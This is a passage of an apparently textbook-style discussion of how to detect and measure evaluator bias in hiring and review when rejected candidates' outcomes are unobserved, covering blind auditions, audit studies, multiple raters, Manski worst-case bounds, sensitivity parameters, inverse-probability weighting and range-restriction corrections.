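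In *Bias in Evaluation Processes*, Celis, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proposed a model that allows for bias in both the level and the spread of scores. It has two parameters, which can differ between groups. The information parameter, τ, is higher when evaluators find it harder to learn about a candidate, for instance because they don't know her school or speak her first language. The risk-aversion parameter measures how much worse it is to overrate a candidate than to underrate her. An evaluator who expects blame for bad hires might give low scores to be safe, and might do so more for some groups than for others.

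The model starts with the distribution of true ability v and a loss function that measures the error of giving a score x. If x is greater than v, the model multiplies the loss by the risk-aversion parameter. It then predicts the score distribution with the smallest average loss among those with an entropy (a measure of spread) of at least τ. This minimization is a way to generate plausible distributions of biased scores, not a calculation that evaluators actually perform.

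If true ability is normally distributed, the loss is the squared error and there is no risk aversion, then the scores are also normal, with the correct mean and a variance of

e^(2τ−1) / 2π.

A higher τ makes the scores noisier, and risk aversion lowers their average. Giving group B a higher τ but no risk aversion reproduces an older "implicit variance" model, in which evaluators are right about B on average but less accurate about individuals. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model does not fit this framework exactly, because dividing by β lowers the minimum possible score, but risk aversion has a similar effect on the average.

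To fit the model, Celis and colleagues took the advantaged group's scores as the true distribution of ability for both groups. For the loss function, they used squared error for exam marks and the logarithm of the ratio x/v for citations, which have a heavy tail. They then searched for the two parameter values that brought the predicted scores closest to the disadvantaged group's actual scores, as measured by total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of scores. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

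They tested this on the marks of 384,977 students in the 2009 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, on citations from a collection of about 47 million papers, and on a simulated social network. The table compares the fit with that of two alternatives, each of which could also add a constant to the scores.

| Data | Two-parameter model | Multiplicative bias | Implicit variance |
|---|---|---|---|
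| Exam marks, by birth category | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Exam marks, by gender | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Citations, by gender | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Simulated network | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

The new model clearly fits the citation data best, but on the exam marks it has little or no advantage over the better of its rivals. A close fit shows only that the model can describe how the two groups' scores differ. Students from poorer families may get lower marks because they went to worse schools, and some of the gap in total citations may come from differences in career length. Celis and colleagues assume that the distribution of the advantaged group's scores is the true distribution for everyone, so their procedure treats all such differences as bias. They acknowledge that if the groups really differ, the model may lead policymakers to choose the wrong remedy.

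The fitted parameters also describe groups rather than individuals. Under multiplicative bias, the firm can correct each B applicant's score by multiplying it by β. Under the richer model, it must make another assumption, for example that bias preserves the order of candidates within a group. Celis and colleagues assumed this when they simulated remedies, so a candidate who outscored 90% of group B had an ability above 90% of the true distribution. But if scores for B are unusually noisy, some of the top scorers will have been lucky.

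### The assumption of equal ability

Both models therefore require the two groups to have the same distribution of true ability. Kleinberg and Raghavan give two reasons for assuming this: in many settings, any real differences seem small compared with the effects of bias, and equal groups are the natural case to understand first. The first reason is a factual claim that a firm would have to support with evidence about its own applicants. The second is a good reason to study the model, but not to believe its estimate for a particular firm.

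The assumption that the groups have identical distributions is useful even without the power law. If it holds and there is no bias, everyone in the pool has the same chance of being the best candidate, so we expect α/(1+α) of the hires to come from B whatever the distribution. The firm in the example would still have expected 10 hires from B, not the 4 it made. It needs the power law only to convert the shortfall into a value of β.

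The main difficulty is that the assumption concerns the people who apply, not the population they come from. If members of group B expect unfair treatment, perhaps only the strongest will apply. B's applicants will then be better than A's, and the estimate of β will be too low. If the firm advertises widely among group B, it may attract more people with little chance of getting the job, and the estimate will be too high.

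For example, Goldin and Rouse (2000), in *Orchestrating Impartiality*, collected audition records from eight American orchestras, many of which had started to hide musicians from the jury behind a screen. In preliminary rounds with no semifinal to follow, women were 1.2 percentage points more likely than men to advance without a screen and 4.8 points less likely with one. Goldin and Rouse suggest that blind auditions attracted a wider range of women, including more who were less qualified, though they could not confirm this directly. If they are right, an analyst who assumed that the men and women had equal ability would have found bias against women in the rounds where the jury could not see who was playing.

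The models also assume that bias stays the same throughout the record. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias in the Long Term* (Celis, Hays and colleagues, 2020) keeps the assumption of equal ability but lets a panel become less biased as it sees how well the people it selected perform. Without a Rooney Rule, a panel with many candidates to choose from rarely selects anyone from the underrated group, so it learns slowly. If a firm adopted such a rule halfway through its 30 years of hiring, a single β would be some average of its earlier and later bias.

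### Hiding who the candidate is

The firm can also compare the marks candidates get with and without their names shown, as suggested earlier for employees' work. This compares each candidate with themselves, so the firm doesn't have to assume equal ability.

Goldin and Rouse made such a comparison by following musicians who auditioned both with and without a screen. A screen might change everyone's chances, so they compared the change for women with the change for men. The table shows the percentage who succeeded at each stage.

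| Stage | Women, screen | Women, no screen | Men, screen | Men, no screen | Relative gain for women (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, no semifinal to follow | 28.6 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 22.5 | 11.6 |
| Preliminary, semifinal to follow | 20.0 | 13.3 | 8.3 | 0 | −1.6 |
| Semifinal | 38.5 | 56.8 | 36.8 | 29.5 | −25.6 |
| Final | 23.5 | 8.7 | 0 | 13.3 | 28.1 |
| Whole audition | 2.7 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 |

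The screen seems to have helped women in some preliminary rounds and in finals but hurt them in semifinals. Goldin and Rouse speculate that juries who could see the musicians may have deliberately helped women reach the final.

Some of these percentages are based on very few attempts. In the finals, women succeeded in 4 of 17 attempts behind a screen and 2 of 23 without one, while men succeeded in 0 of 12 with a screen and 2 of 15 without. After adjusting for other factors, Goldin and Rouse estimated that the screen raised women's relative chances by 11 percentage points in preliminary rounds without a semifinal and by 33 in finals, with standard errors of about 7 and 18. For the whole audition, they estimated an increase of about 1 percentage point, with a standard error of 1.3. An increase of that size would be large because fewer than 3% of candidates win an audition, but the data are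 also compatible with no effect.

Something other than the screen may also have changed between a musician's auditions. Women might have improved faster than men, or the orchestras that used screens might have been fairer anyway. To allow for the second possibility, Goldin and Rouse looked separately at three orchestras that had changed their policy. The estimated benefit to women was still positive, at 4 points, but its standard error was almost as large.

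The study became famous, and in 2019 it attracted a lot of criticism. Hot Air (2019) quotes the data scientist Jonatan Pallesen, who concluded that it contained "no statistically significant evidence" that blind auditions help women. The Japan Times column *Blind auditions help women succeed* (2019) discusses the statistician Andrew Gelman's complaint that he could not trace the study's claim of a 50% increase in women's chances of advancing. (The rates of 28.6% and 19.3% in the table would give about this figure.) The column defends the study, partly on the grounds that blind auditions are a real practice rather than a laboratory invention. That is a good reason to care about the question, but it doesn't make the estimates more precise. Goldin and Rouse had acknowledged the large standard errors and argued from the overall weight of the evidence. Their method was sound, but they had too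 few musicians to measure the bias accurately.

Hiding identity can also reveal bias in the other direction. Independent Women's *Another look at blind auditions and sexism in orchestra hiring* (2019) cites a trial with more than 2,000 managers in the Australian Public Service, in which hiding applicants' sex made women less likely to be shortlisted. This suggests the managers had been favouring women.

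Academic journals can run a cleaner comparison than orchestras because an editor can send the same manuscript to some reviewers with the authors' names and to others without them. The work therefore cannot improve between the two evaluations. Single-blind review hides only the reviewers' identities, while double-blind review also hides the authors'. Goldin and Rouse liken the screen to double-blind review, and cite Rebecca Blank's work on its use at the *American Economic Review* as further evidence that hiding identity promotes impartiality.

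Suppose papers from group A average 6.2 out of 10 when reviewers see names and 6.0 when they don't, and papers from group B average 5.0 with names and 5.4 without. Names raise A's scores by 0.2 and lower B's by 0.4, so they account for 0.6 of the 1.2-point gap. The other 0.6 could be a real difference in quality. It could also be bias against topics or writing styles more common in group B, which would affect scores whether or not reviewers saw names.

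### Identical applications under different names

Researchers can also send employers made-up applications that are identical except for the name, and count how many get a reply. Because the names are assigned at random, any systematic difference in replies comes from what employers infer or feel about the name.

Queer Majority's *Success! Men Now Face More Hiring Discrimination Than Women* is an essay by researchers who combined many such experiments on gender. They found that bias against women in stereotypically male and gender-neutral jobs had disappeared or reversed over time, while bias against men in stereotypically female jobs had persisted. A firm therefore cannot safely use a bias estimate from another occupation or an earlier decade.

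Some widely repeated figures are not evidence. A newspaper article described an experiment with 5,000 CVs in which 54% of women got interview offers when their CVs hid identifying details, but only 5% did when their CVs included names. Pallesen reports in *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination* that no such study exists.

Even a well-run audit does not measure true ability, because the applicants are fictitious and never do the job. It also does not show whether employers are making a mistake. An employer may treat two identical CVs differently out of dislike, or because it believes that people from one group tend to do better or worse than their CVs suggest. The audit detects unequal treatment in both cases, but testing that belief requires evidence about real people's ability.

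A difference in reply rates is also hard to convert into a bias parameter, because it depends on how high a score employers require. Suppose employers' scores for a CV are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, and they deduct 3 points if the name suggests group B. If employers reply only when the score is at least 10 points above the average for the A version, 16% will reply to the A version and 10% to the B version. If they reply whenever the score is above that average, the figures are 50% and 38%. The same penalty produces a gap of about 6 percentage points in the first case and 12 in the second, while the ratio between the reply rates falls from about 1.6 to 1.3.

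Researchers can avoid this problem by varying qualifications as well as names. If applicants from B need two more years of experience to get as many replies as applicants from A, these employers' penalty against B is equivalent to two years of experience. The firm could then compare this penalty with the weight it gives experience in its own scores, although it would still be relying on other employers' behaviour as a guide to its own.

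### Several raters

Many organisations already have several people score each candidate, and differences between their scores contain information about bias. Suppose each score is

S = Y* − h + noise,

where h is the rater's harshness. Rater 1 gives Carla 70 and Dan 60, and rater 2 gives Dan 54 and Ella 66. Ignoring noise, Dan's scores show that rater 2 is 6 points harsher. Rater 1 would therefore have given Ella 72, so she ranks above Carla even though her recorded score is lower.

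Carla and Ella had no rater in common, but the firm can still compare them because each shared a rater with Dan. In general, the firm can compare two raters if a chain of shared candidates links them. If rater 3 sees only Farid and Grace, and nobody else scores either of them, the firm can't tell whether his high scores reflect generosity or better candidates. It would have to assume that his candidates had about the same average ability as the other raters' candidates, which is reasonable if it assigned candidates at random.

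One shared candidate is enough to determine the difference in harshness between two raters only if their scores contain no noise. If the random part of each score has a standard deviation of 8 points, the estimated difference between two raters who share n candidates has a standard error of 11.3/√n. They would need to share 128 candidates to reduce it to 1 point. If two raters are connected only through a chain of three others, with n shared candidates at each of the four links, the standard error doubles because the errors accumulate across the links.

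The same approach can show whether some raters are more biased than others. Suppose each rater deducts a penalty from the scores of group B's members, in addition to their general harshness, and its size can vary by rater. Raters 1 and 2 score the same large set of candidates, and group B is 9 points behind on rater 1's scores and 5 points behind on rater 2's. Rater 1's penalty must then be 4 points larger. But as with the supervisors' ratings and the biased test, we can't tell from the difference how large either penalty is, so a bias that all the raters share can't be detected. Adding more raters doesn't help, because each one adds another unknown penalty.

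One set of fair scores, such as blind marks for the same candidates' written work, would be enough to determine every rater's penalty. If group B scored 3 points lower on those, rater 1's penalty would be 6 and rater 2's would be 2. Interviewers can rarely avoid learning who the candidate is, so the firm may have to look for signs of interview bias in the outcomes of the people it hired.

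## The range of answers the data allow without further assumptions

The outcomes of the firm's 300 hires limit the possible success rate of all 1,000 applicants. As shown earlier, that rate is 24% if all 700 rejected applicants would have failed and 94% if all would have succeeded. Its exact value depends on λ, the success rate the rejected applicants would have had, but it lies in this range however biased the interviewers were.

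### Worst-case bounds

The same reasoning works for any selection. If a decision-maker accepts a share q of the candidates, and a share p of those succeed, then

pq ≤ P(Y* = 1) ≤ pq + (1 − q).

Charles Manski published these worst-case bounds in 1989, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) restates them. The range is as wide as the share of applicants rejected, so it spans 70 percentage points here and would span 10 at a firm that hired 90% of its applicants. Without further assumptions, no analysis of the same records can narrow it.

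The bounds also work for averages, as long as the outcome has a known minimum and maximum. If a firm hires 30% of applicants and those hires average 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, the average for all applicants would be between 21 and 91. Sales have no maximum, so a firm that measures success by sales can't put an upper limit on the average.

Splitting the applicants by experience doesn't narrow the overall range on its own. The range is 45% to 95% for the 400 experienced applicants and 10% to 93% for the 600 inexperienced ones, and the weighted averages of these limits are still 24% and 94%. Splitting by group shows how little the firm knows about bias. The success rate of all applicants could be anywhere from 32% to 92% in group A and from 16% to 96% in group B, so A's rate could be anywhere from 64 points below B's to 76 points above it.

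Dominitz and Manski give a more extreme example from a US election poll in May 2024. Fewer than 1.4% of the people in the sample responded, and 54.4% of those who did supported Donald Trump. Without any assumption about those who did not respond, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%.

### Assumptions that narrow the range

The firm might assume that the people it rejected were no better on average than the people it hired. This is a monotone restriction, which specifies the direction of a difference but not its size, and it lowers the top of the range to 80%. If the firm also assumes that the people it rejected would have succeeded at least half as often as those it hired, λ is at least 40% and the bottom of the range rises to 0.24 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 52%.

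| Assumption about the rejected | λ | Success rate of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 24–94% |
| No better than the hires | 0–80% | 24–80% |
| Also at least half as successful as the hires | 40–80% | 52–80% |
| Both limits, applied separately to experienced and inexperienced applicants | 34–69% | 48–72% |
| As successful as hires with the same experience (missing at random) | 69% | 72% |

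The fourth row shows when recorded traits become useful. Most of the rejected candidates were inexperienced, and inexperienced hires succeeded only 60% of the time, so comparing rejected candidates with hires who had similar experience lowers both limits.

The first assumption is reasonable if the interviewers have any skill, and it can hold even if they are somewhat prejudiced. In the earlier example, where the evaluator was harsh on group B, 35% of the people she rejected from B would have succeeded, still far below the 80% of those hired. The assumption could fail if the firm turns away overqualified people who would have done very well.

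The second assumption, that rejected candidates would have succeeded at least half as often as accepted ones, is riskier. In the same example, only 140 or 200 of the 700 rejected candidates would have succeeded, depending on which account of group B was right. The overall success rate was therefore 38% or 44%, and a firm that reported a range of 52% to 80% would have been wrong in both cases. The firm would need some reason to believe the assumption, even though it may sound cautious.

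### Why the data cannot test missing at random

The single number in the last row of the table depends on the assumption that outcomes are missing at random. The firm's files can't provide evidence for this assumption, because the two populations of applicants below would have produced exactly the same files.

| | Experienced | Inexperienced |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 600 |
| Hires | 200 | 100 |
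| Hires who succeed | 180 | 60 |
| Rejected who would have succeeded, first population | 180 of 200 | 300 of 500 |
| Rejected who would have succeeded, second population | 100 of 200 | 100 of 500 |

Outcomes are missing at random in the first population, where hiring everyone would give a success rate of 72%. In the second, the interviewers noticed real signs of ability that they didn't record, and the rate would be 44%. A statistical test can use only the first three rows, so it would give the same result for both.

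The same construction works for any population in which every kind of candidate has some chance of acceptance. You leave the accepted candidates as they are and give rejected candidates the same distribution of true ability as accepted candidates with the same traits. The new population satisfies missing at random and would generate the same records as the old one. *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) proves the general result. The original model and its counterpart fit the observed data equally well but usually make different predictions about the missing outcomes. *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (2026) also notes that such a counterpart exists for every distribution of observed data.

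A model in which interviewers responded to unrecorded signs of ability may fit better than a simple model that assumes outcomes are missing at random. The better fit doesn't show that this assumption is false, because another model that also assumes outcomes are missing at random would fit just as well as the first.

According to a theorem in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018), missing at random is testable if and only if more than one variable has missing values, but this doesn't help the firm much. If the firm had supervisors' ratings for most of its hires and test results for some, it could check whether hires with and without test results had similar ratings. A difference between otherwise similar hires would show that something was wrong. But both measures are missing for everyone the firm rejected, so passing the check would give the firm no information about them.

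### Limiting how far the rejected may differ

The firm can't test the assumption, but it can calculate how much its conclusions would change if the assumption were wrong by a given amount. This is called a sensitivity analysis, and the number that sets the amount is called a sensitivity parameter. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) develops a general version for selective labels.

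They start from the difference between rejected and accepted candidates with the same recorded traits:

δ(x) = P(Y* = 1 | D = 0, X = x) − P(Y* = 1 | D = 1, X = x).

If accepted candidates with traits x succeed at a rate μ(x), and the decision-maker rejects a share π₀(x) of candidates with those traits, the success rate of all such candidates is

μ(x) + π₀(x)δ(x).

The analyst chooses a lower and an upper limit for δ(x). Setting both to zero amounts to assuming that outcomes are missing at random, and letting δ(x) range from −μ(x) to 1 − μ(x) gives the worst-case bounds. A simple intermediate choice is to assume that rejected candidates succeed at some multiple of the rate for similar accepted candidates, and to limit that multiple. The fourth row of the earlier table used multiples from 0.5 to 1.

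The analyst can also set limits using a proxy, an outcome observed for everyone. A bank might know whether the people it turned down defaulted on a credit card. Suppose card and loan outcomes match for 90% of the customers it lent to, and 8% of the rejected defaulted on their cards. If the match is equally good among the rejected, their loan default rate would be at least 10% − 8% = 2% and at most 10% + 8% = 18%. The bank can't test this assumption, but it may be easier to defend than assuming that outcomes are missing at random.

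The same limits give a range for the performance of a predictor. Suppose a model gives every experienced applicant a 90% chance of success and every inexperienced one a 60% chance, which are the rates among the hires. If an applicant's true chance of success is p and the model predicts s, the expected squared error is

s² + (1 − 2s)p.

The error changes steadily with p, so it is smallest and largest at the limits of p. The model's mean squared error among the hires is 0.14. If outcomes are missing at random, it is 0.18 for all applicants, because a larger share of them than of the hires are inexperienced, and inexperienced people are harder to predict. If the rejected would succeed between half as often and exactly as often as similar hires, the error for all applicants is between 0.18 and 0.28, which is entirely above the figure for the hires alone.

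Finding the range for some performance measures takes an extra step because the missing outcomes affect both the numerator and the denominator of a fraction. Suppose the firm wants to know what share of the applicants who would succeed are experienced. The share is highest, at 360 out of 570 (63%), if rejected experienced applicants do as well as possible and rejected inexperienced ones do as badly as possible. It is lowest, at 270 out of 630 (43%), in the opposite case. Rambachan and colleagues use an optimisation method to find these extremes when there are many traits.

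The researchers applied this approach to 372,346 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. The bank funded about a third of them, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. The researchers built a credit score from the funded loans, then assumed that unfunded applicants would have defaulted at least as often as similar funded ones, but at no more than some multiple of that rate.

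The mean squared error is 0.143 if the multiple is 1, so that outcomes are missing at random, and between 0.138 and 0.182 if the multiple can be up to 2. The AUC is 0.637 if the multiple is 1 and between 0.575 and 0.705 if it can be up to 1.5. The researchers also built new scores that allow for higher default among the unfunded. If the bank funded only the third of applicants with the lowest predicted risk, switching to the score that allows for a multiple of 2 would change the decision on 10.1% of all applications.

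The score's squared error was also larger for applicants with below-median incomes (0.169) than for those with higher incomes (0.136). This ordering holds for every multiple below 1.69. At 1.69, the two ranges begin to overlap, so the groups could have equal errors. This multiple is the breakdown value, the smallest departure from missing at random that could overturn a conclusion. Anyone who attributes the difference to missing outcomes would have to argue that some unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones.

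I would trust this breakdown value less than the method, for two reasons.

 

Assuming that unfunded applicants were no safer than funded ones is itself a monotone restriction, and a doubtful one here. As Rambachan and colleagues point out, some unfunded applicants had turned the bank down, perhaps for a better offer elsewhere, and they may be unusually safe borrowers. Allowing for them would widen both ranges and could only lower the breakdown value. The size of the errors is also odd. With a default rate of 2%, predicting that nobody defaults would give a squared error of only 0.02 among funded loans, so the reported levels are probably less informative than the changes in them.

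### When the worst errors are among the rejected

A lender or hospital may care more about a model's largest errors than about its average error. In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) derived bounds for the average error in the worst 5% or 10% of cases, a quantity known in finance as conditional value-at-risk.

Missing outcomes can make it impossible to tell which of two models has the higher average error on the half of the population it predicts worst. In an example from Mansouri, outcomes are known for a quarter of the population, and half of those are successes. One model predicts failure for everyone and the other predicts success for everyone, so each is wrong in half of the known cases. If everyone else would fail, the average error in the worst half is 25% for the first model and 100% for the second. These figures are reversed if everyone else would succeed.

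Mansouri limits the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, rather than the success rate. If 80% of similar accepted candidates succeed, their odds are 4 to 1. An odds limit of 2 then allows the rejected candidates' odds to range from 2 to 1 to 8 to 1, which means a success rate between 67% and 89%. To find the highest possible tail error, the method gives each rejected candidate the largest permitted chance of whichever outcome, success or failure, would make the model's error larger. To find the lowest, it gives that outcome the smallest permitted chance.

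Mansouri applied the method to 390,644 applications to the online lender LendingClub in 2012, using repayment records for the 53,367 loans it issued. The table shows the average squared error in the worst 5% of cases for three models.

| Model | Issued loans only | All applicants, missing at random | All applicants, odds limit 2 | All applicants, odds limit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting (many small decision trees) | 0.795 | 0.733 | 0.703–0.759 | 0.682–0.773 |
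| Logistic regression | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.770–0.831 | 0.745–0.843 |
| Logistic regression with extra weight on defaults | 0.661 | 0.813 | 0.782–0.833 | 0.757–0.841 |

The model that looks best on issued loans has the highest estimated error for all applicants. Gradient boosting is better than both alternatives at an odds limit of 2, but at 3 the ranges overlap. These estimates rely heavily on extrapolation because nearly half of the applications had credit scores below 660, and LendingClub issued no loans in that group. The overlap assumption therefore fails, and the reference default rates for those applicants come entirely from the model.

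A second experiment is more convincing because the answers were known. Mansouri took the issued loans and hid about 55% of the outcomes so that the true odds ratio was 3. Repeating this 20 times and comparing three pairs of models each time gave 60 comparisons of the worst 5% of cases and 60 of the worst 10%. Assuming the outcomes were missing at random gave a verdict in all 120 comparisons, but 16 were wrong. The ranges computed with the correct odds limit gave a verdict in only 37 comparisons, all correct, and left 83 undecided, including every comparison of the worst 10%. The analyst had to know the correct limit to avoid the errors this way.

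### The case for reporting a range

Manski has long argued that researchers should accept a less precise answer rather than rely on assumptions they can't defend. His "law of decreasing credibility" holds that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible, and he calls precise conclusions from indefensible assumptions "incredible certitude". In the poll, assuming that data are missing at random turns a range of 0.7% to 99.4% into an estimate of 54.4%, but the precision comes entirely from the assumption. Dominitz and Manski, responding to hopes that AI will solve such problems, report that the published machine-learning methods they found mostly fill in missing values by making the same assumption.

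A common defence of the assumption that outcomes are missing at random is that it becomes more believable as researchers record more traits, as the statistician Donald Rubin argued in 1977. Dominitz and Manski reply that this isn't true in general. For example, suppose a manager hires all his friends and nobody else, and half of his friends and half of the other applicants are able. Outcomes are then missing at random. Now suppose the firm also records who made the shortlist, which consisted of the manager's friends and every other able applicant. Among people on the shortlist, half of those hired are able, but all of those rejected are, so the assumption no longer holds once researchers take the shortlist into account. Still, recording what interviewers noticed and used will often help.

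An obvious objection to Manski's position is that the bounds are often too wide to act on. The firm's range of 24% to 94% has a lower limit above zero only because it includes the people already hired. The data alone give no information about the outcomes of those rejected. Dominitz and Manski accept that ignoring credible information is also a mistake, one they call nihilism. They recommend assumptions like those above, which limit how much missing outcomes can differ from observed ones, provided the analyst can justify the limits.

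Whether a range is too wide depends on the decision. Suppose a successful hire gains the firm £30,000 and a failed one costs it £20,000. Hiring a randomly chosen rejected applicant then makes money on average if λ, the share of rejected applicants who would succeed, is above 40%. If the firm can defend a range of 40% to 80% for λ, it should hire, even though the range is 40 points wide. A range of 35% to 45% would be much narrower but would not settle the decision, because it includes values on both sides of 40%.

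When the range doesn't settle whether to hire, the firm can use one of several rules from decision theory, which Dominitz and Manski (2024) compare in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*. Suppose λ could be anything from 0 to 1. A firm that wants to limit its worst possible loss would not hire, since hiring could cost £20,000. A firm that follows the minimax-regret rule would pick the option with the smallest possible shortfall from the best choice. It would hire, because hiring could turn out at most £20,000 worse than not hiring, while not hiring could turn out £30,000 worse than hiring. A third firm might assign probabilities to the values of λ and maximise its expected gain. Dominitz and Manski prefer minimax regret but acknowledge that no rule is best in every situation. A firm can therefore make a decision even when the range is wide,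 but its choice will depend partly on its attitude to risk.

### Choosing and reporting a sensitivity parameter

The firm should choose its limits before it sees which ones give the answer it wants. It can start by asking people who know the applicants, for example, how many of 100 rejected applicants with a given background would have succeeded. In a psychiatric trial described in *How much can we learn about missing data?*, researchers asked experts how far the average scores of patients with missing results might differ from those of the other patients. Most answers were within 10 points in either direction, and the researchers used the answers to set the range of the sensitivity parameter.

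Mansouri gives a formula for converting such answers into an odds limit. If 10% of observed cases default and experts put the rate among missing cases between 5% and 20%, the limit is 2.25, because the odds at 20% are 2.25 times those at 10%. An odds limit allows differences in both directions, which may be more than the experts intended. If they think between 50% and 80% of rejected applicants would have succeeded, compared with 80% of hires, the odds limit is 4, which also allows a success rate of 94% among rejected applicants. Separate upper and lower limits would represent their opinion better.

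To study bias, the firm should let the parameter differ between groups. Let r be the success rate of the rejected as a fraction of the rate among hires. The success rates of all applicants are then

Group A: 0.32 + 0.48r_A

Group B: 0.16 + 0.64r_B.

If r is the same for both groups, A comes out ahead for every r below 1. But an evaluator who is harsh on B rejects abler people from B than from A, which makes r_B larger than r_A. In the earlier example of a harsh evaluator, r_A was 0.25 and r_B about 0.44, and both groups had a true success rate of 44%. Using a single r there would have assumed away the bias the analyst was looking for. *Allowing for missing outcome data and incomplete uptake of randomised interventions*, which analyses a trial of an online alcohol programme, also lets its parameter differ between the two randomised groups, because the estimated effect is most sensitive to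 such differences.

Past data can suggest limits, but only if conditions have stayed the same. Dominitz and Manski raise this concern about pollsters using errors in old polls to judge new ones. Mansouri also warns that a limit that holds on average for all experienced applicants may not hold for those from a particular university.

A useful report gives the range of answers for several values of the parameter, along with the breakdown value for each main conclusion. Readers who disagree with the firm's preferred limits on the parameter can look up the answer under their own. To persuade them that the rejected candidates were just like similar hires, the firm would need evidence of how it made its decisions, ideally a record of the rule it followed. The report should also show sampling error separately, since a larger sample would reduce that but not the rest of the range. With only 300 hires,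 sampling error widens the firm's range from 52% to 80% to about 49% to 85%.

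## Correcting when the selection rule is recorded

Some firms have a record of the rule they used to accept or reject candidates. Suppose a firm hired half of its experienced applicants and a sixth of its inexperienced ones, choosing at random within each group. Ability could then affect an applicant's chances only through experience, so outcomes are missing at random because of how the firm chose.

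Few firms hire at random, but many have written hiring rules. A firm can check whether managers followed its rule by applying it to old applications and comparing the results with the actual decisions. If the rule was to hire everyone above a certain test score, but managers turned down 20 people who qualified, they must have used information that the rule leaves out.

### Weighting hires by their chance of acceptance

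If a firm records its selection rule, it can estimate the success rate of all its applicants by giving more weight to hires who had a smaller chance of acceptance.

| | Experienced | Inexperienced |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 600 |
| Hires | 200 | 100 |
| Chance of acceptance | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Weight of each hire | 2 | 6 |
| Hires who succeed | 180 | 60 |
| Weighted successes | 360 | 360 |

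Each experienced hire stands for two applicants and each inexperienced hire for six. The weighted successes add up to 720 out of 1,000, or 72%. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. If π(x) is the chance of acceptance for candidates with traits x, the formula is

P(Y* = 1) = E[DY / π(X)],

where the average covers all candidates and the rejected count as zero. Only a share π(x) of the candidates with traits x contribute anything, and dividing by π(x) makes up for the others.

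The earlier calculation, which gave rejected applicants the success rate of hires with the same experience, also produced 72%. The two methods always agree when there are only a few kinds of candidate and plenty of hires of each kind. With dozens of traits, filling in the missing outcomes requires a model of who succeeds, whereas weighting requires only the chances of acceptance, which this firm already knows. The same weights also correct other averages, such as the prediction error in the earlier example, which rises from 0.14 among the hires to 0.18 among all applicants.

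Large weights make the estimate unstable. With 100 inexperienced hires, the 95% margin of error around the 72% is about 6 percentage points. If the firm had hired only 10 inexperienced applicants, each would have a weight of 60, so one more failure would lower the estimate by 6 points, and the margin of error would be about 18 points.

### Below a cutoff

Weighting cannot correct for selection when overlap fails, as happens under a strict cutoff. Suppose the firm instead gives everyone a test and hires the 300 applicants who score at least 70. Each hire has a weight of 1, and nobody below 70 was hired, so the weighted success rate is just the success rate of the hires.

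The firm has to extrapolate to estimate how the other 700 would have done. Suppose 90% of hires with scores in the 90s succeed, 80% of those in the 80s and 70% of those in the 70s, with 100 hires in each band. Half of the rejected applicants scored in the 60s and half in the 50s. Three possibilities fit the hires' results equally well. If the pattern continues in a straight line, 60% of applicants in the 60s and 50% of those in the 50s would have succeeded, and the success rate of all applicants is 62.5%. The job may instead require some basic skill that most people below 70 lack, so that only 20% and 10% would have succeeded, and the overall rate is 34.5%. Or success rates may stop falling below 80, so that 70% of both bands would have succeeded, and the overall rate is 73%.

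Applicants who scored 69, just below the cutoff, are probably much like those who scored 70, unless ability changes abruptly at that point. The firm can therefore learn a good deal from its hires about what would happen if it lowered the cutoff by a point or two, but very little about applicants who scored 50.

### Correcting a correlation for range restriction

Psychologists who study hiring tests usually measure a test by its correlation with job performance. This correlation tends to be lower among hires than it would be among all applicants, because hires have a narrower range of scores. They call this range restriction, and have long corrected for it by extrapolating from hires to all applicants, assuming that the relation between score and performance is the same for everyone.

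Suppose test scores and supervisors' ratings have a correlation of 0.30 among the hires, and both have a standard deviation of 10. Each extra test point then goes with 0.3 extra rating points on average, and ratings vary around this regression line with a standard deviation of about 9.5. Among all applicants, test scores have a standard deviation of 15. If the same line and the same variation around it apply to all applicants, differences in test scores would account for a standard deviation of 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 in ratings. The total standard deviation of ratings would be √(4.5² + 9.5²), or about 10.5, and the correlation would be 4.5/10.5, or about 0.43.

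The general formula is

r_c = r·u / √(1 + r²(u² − 1)),

where r is the correlation among the accepted and u is the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by that among the accepted, here 1.5. The correction grows with selectivity. If scores follow a normal distribution and a firm hires exactly the top 30%, u is about 1.9 and a correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.52. If it hires the top 10%, u is about 2.4 and the corrected figure is 0.61.

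The same line also estimates the ability of the people the firm rejected. If they scored 24 points lower than the hires on average, the line predicts that their ratings would be about 7 points lower.

The formula requires that the firm selected on the test score itself, that the relation between scores and ratings is a straight line, and that ratings vary around the line by the same amount at every score. The correction will be too small if higher scores stop mattering above some level, because the line among the hires will be too flat, and too large if scores matter only near the top. A wartime experiment, described later, allows a direct check on such corrections because it trained pilots regardless of their test scores.

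The correction is harder if the firm selected on something other than the test. Suppose it hired the 10% of applicants who did best at interview and tested them only after they started work. If interview and test results had a correlation of 0.5 among applicants, the standard deviation of test scores among the hires would be about 89% of that among applicants. With a correlation of 0.7 it would be 77%, and if the firm had selected on the test itself, 41%. Formulas exist for selection on a third variable, but they require its relation to both the test and the outcome, and employers rarely record everything that went into an interviewer's impression.

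### The dispute over hiring tests

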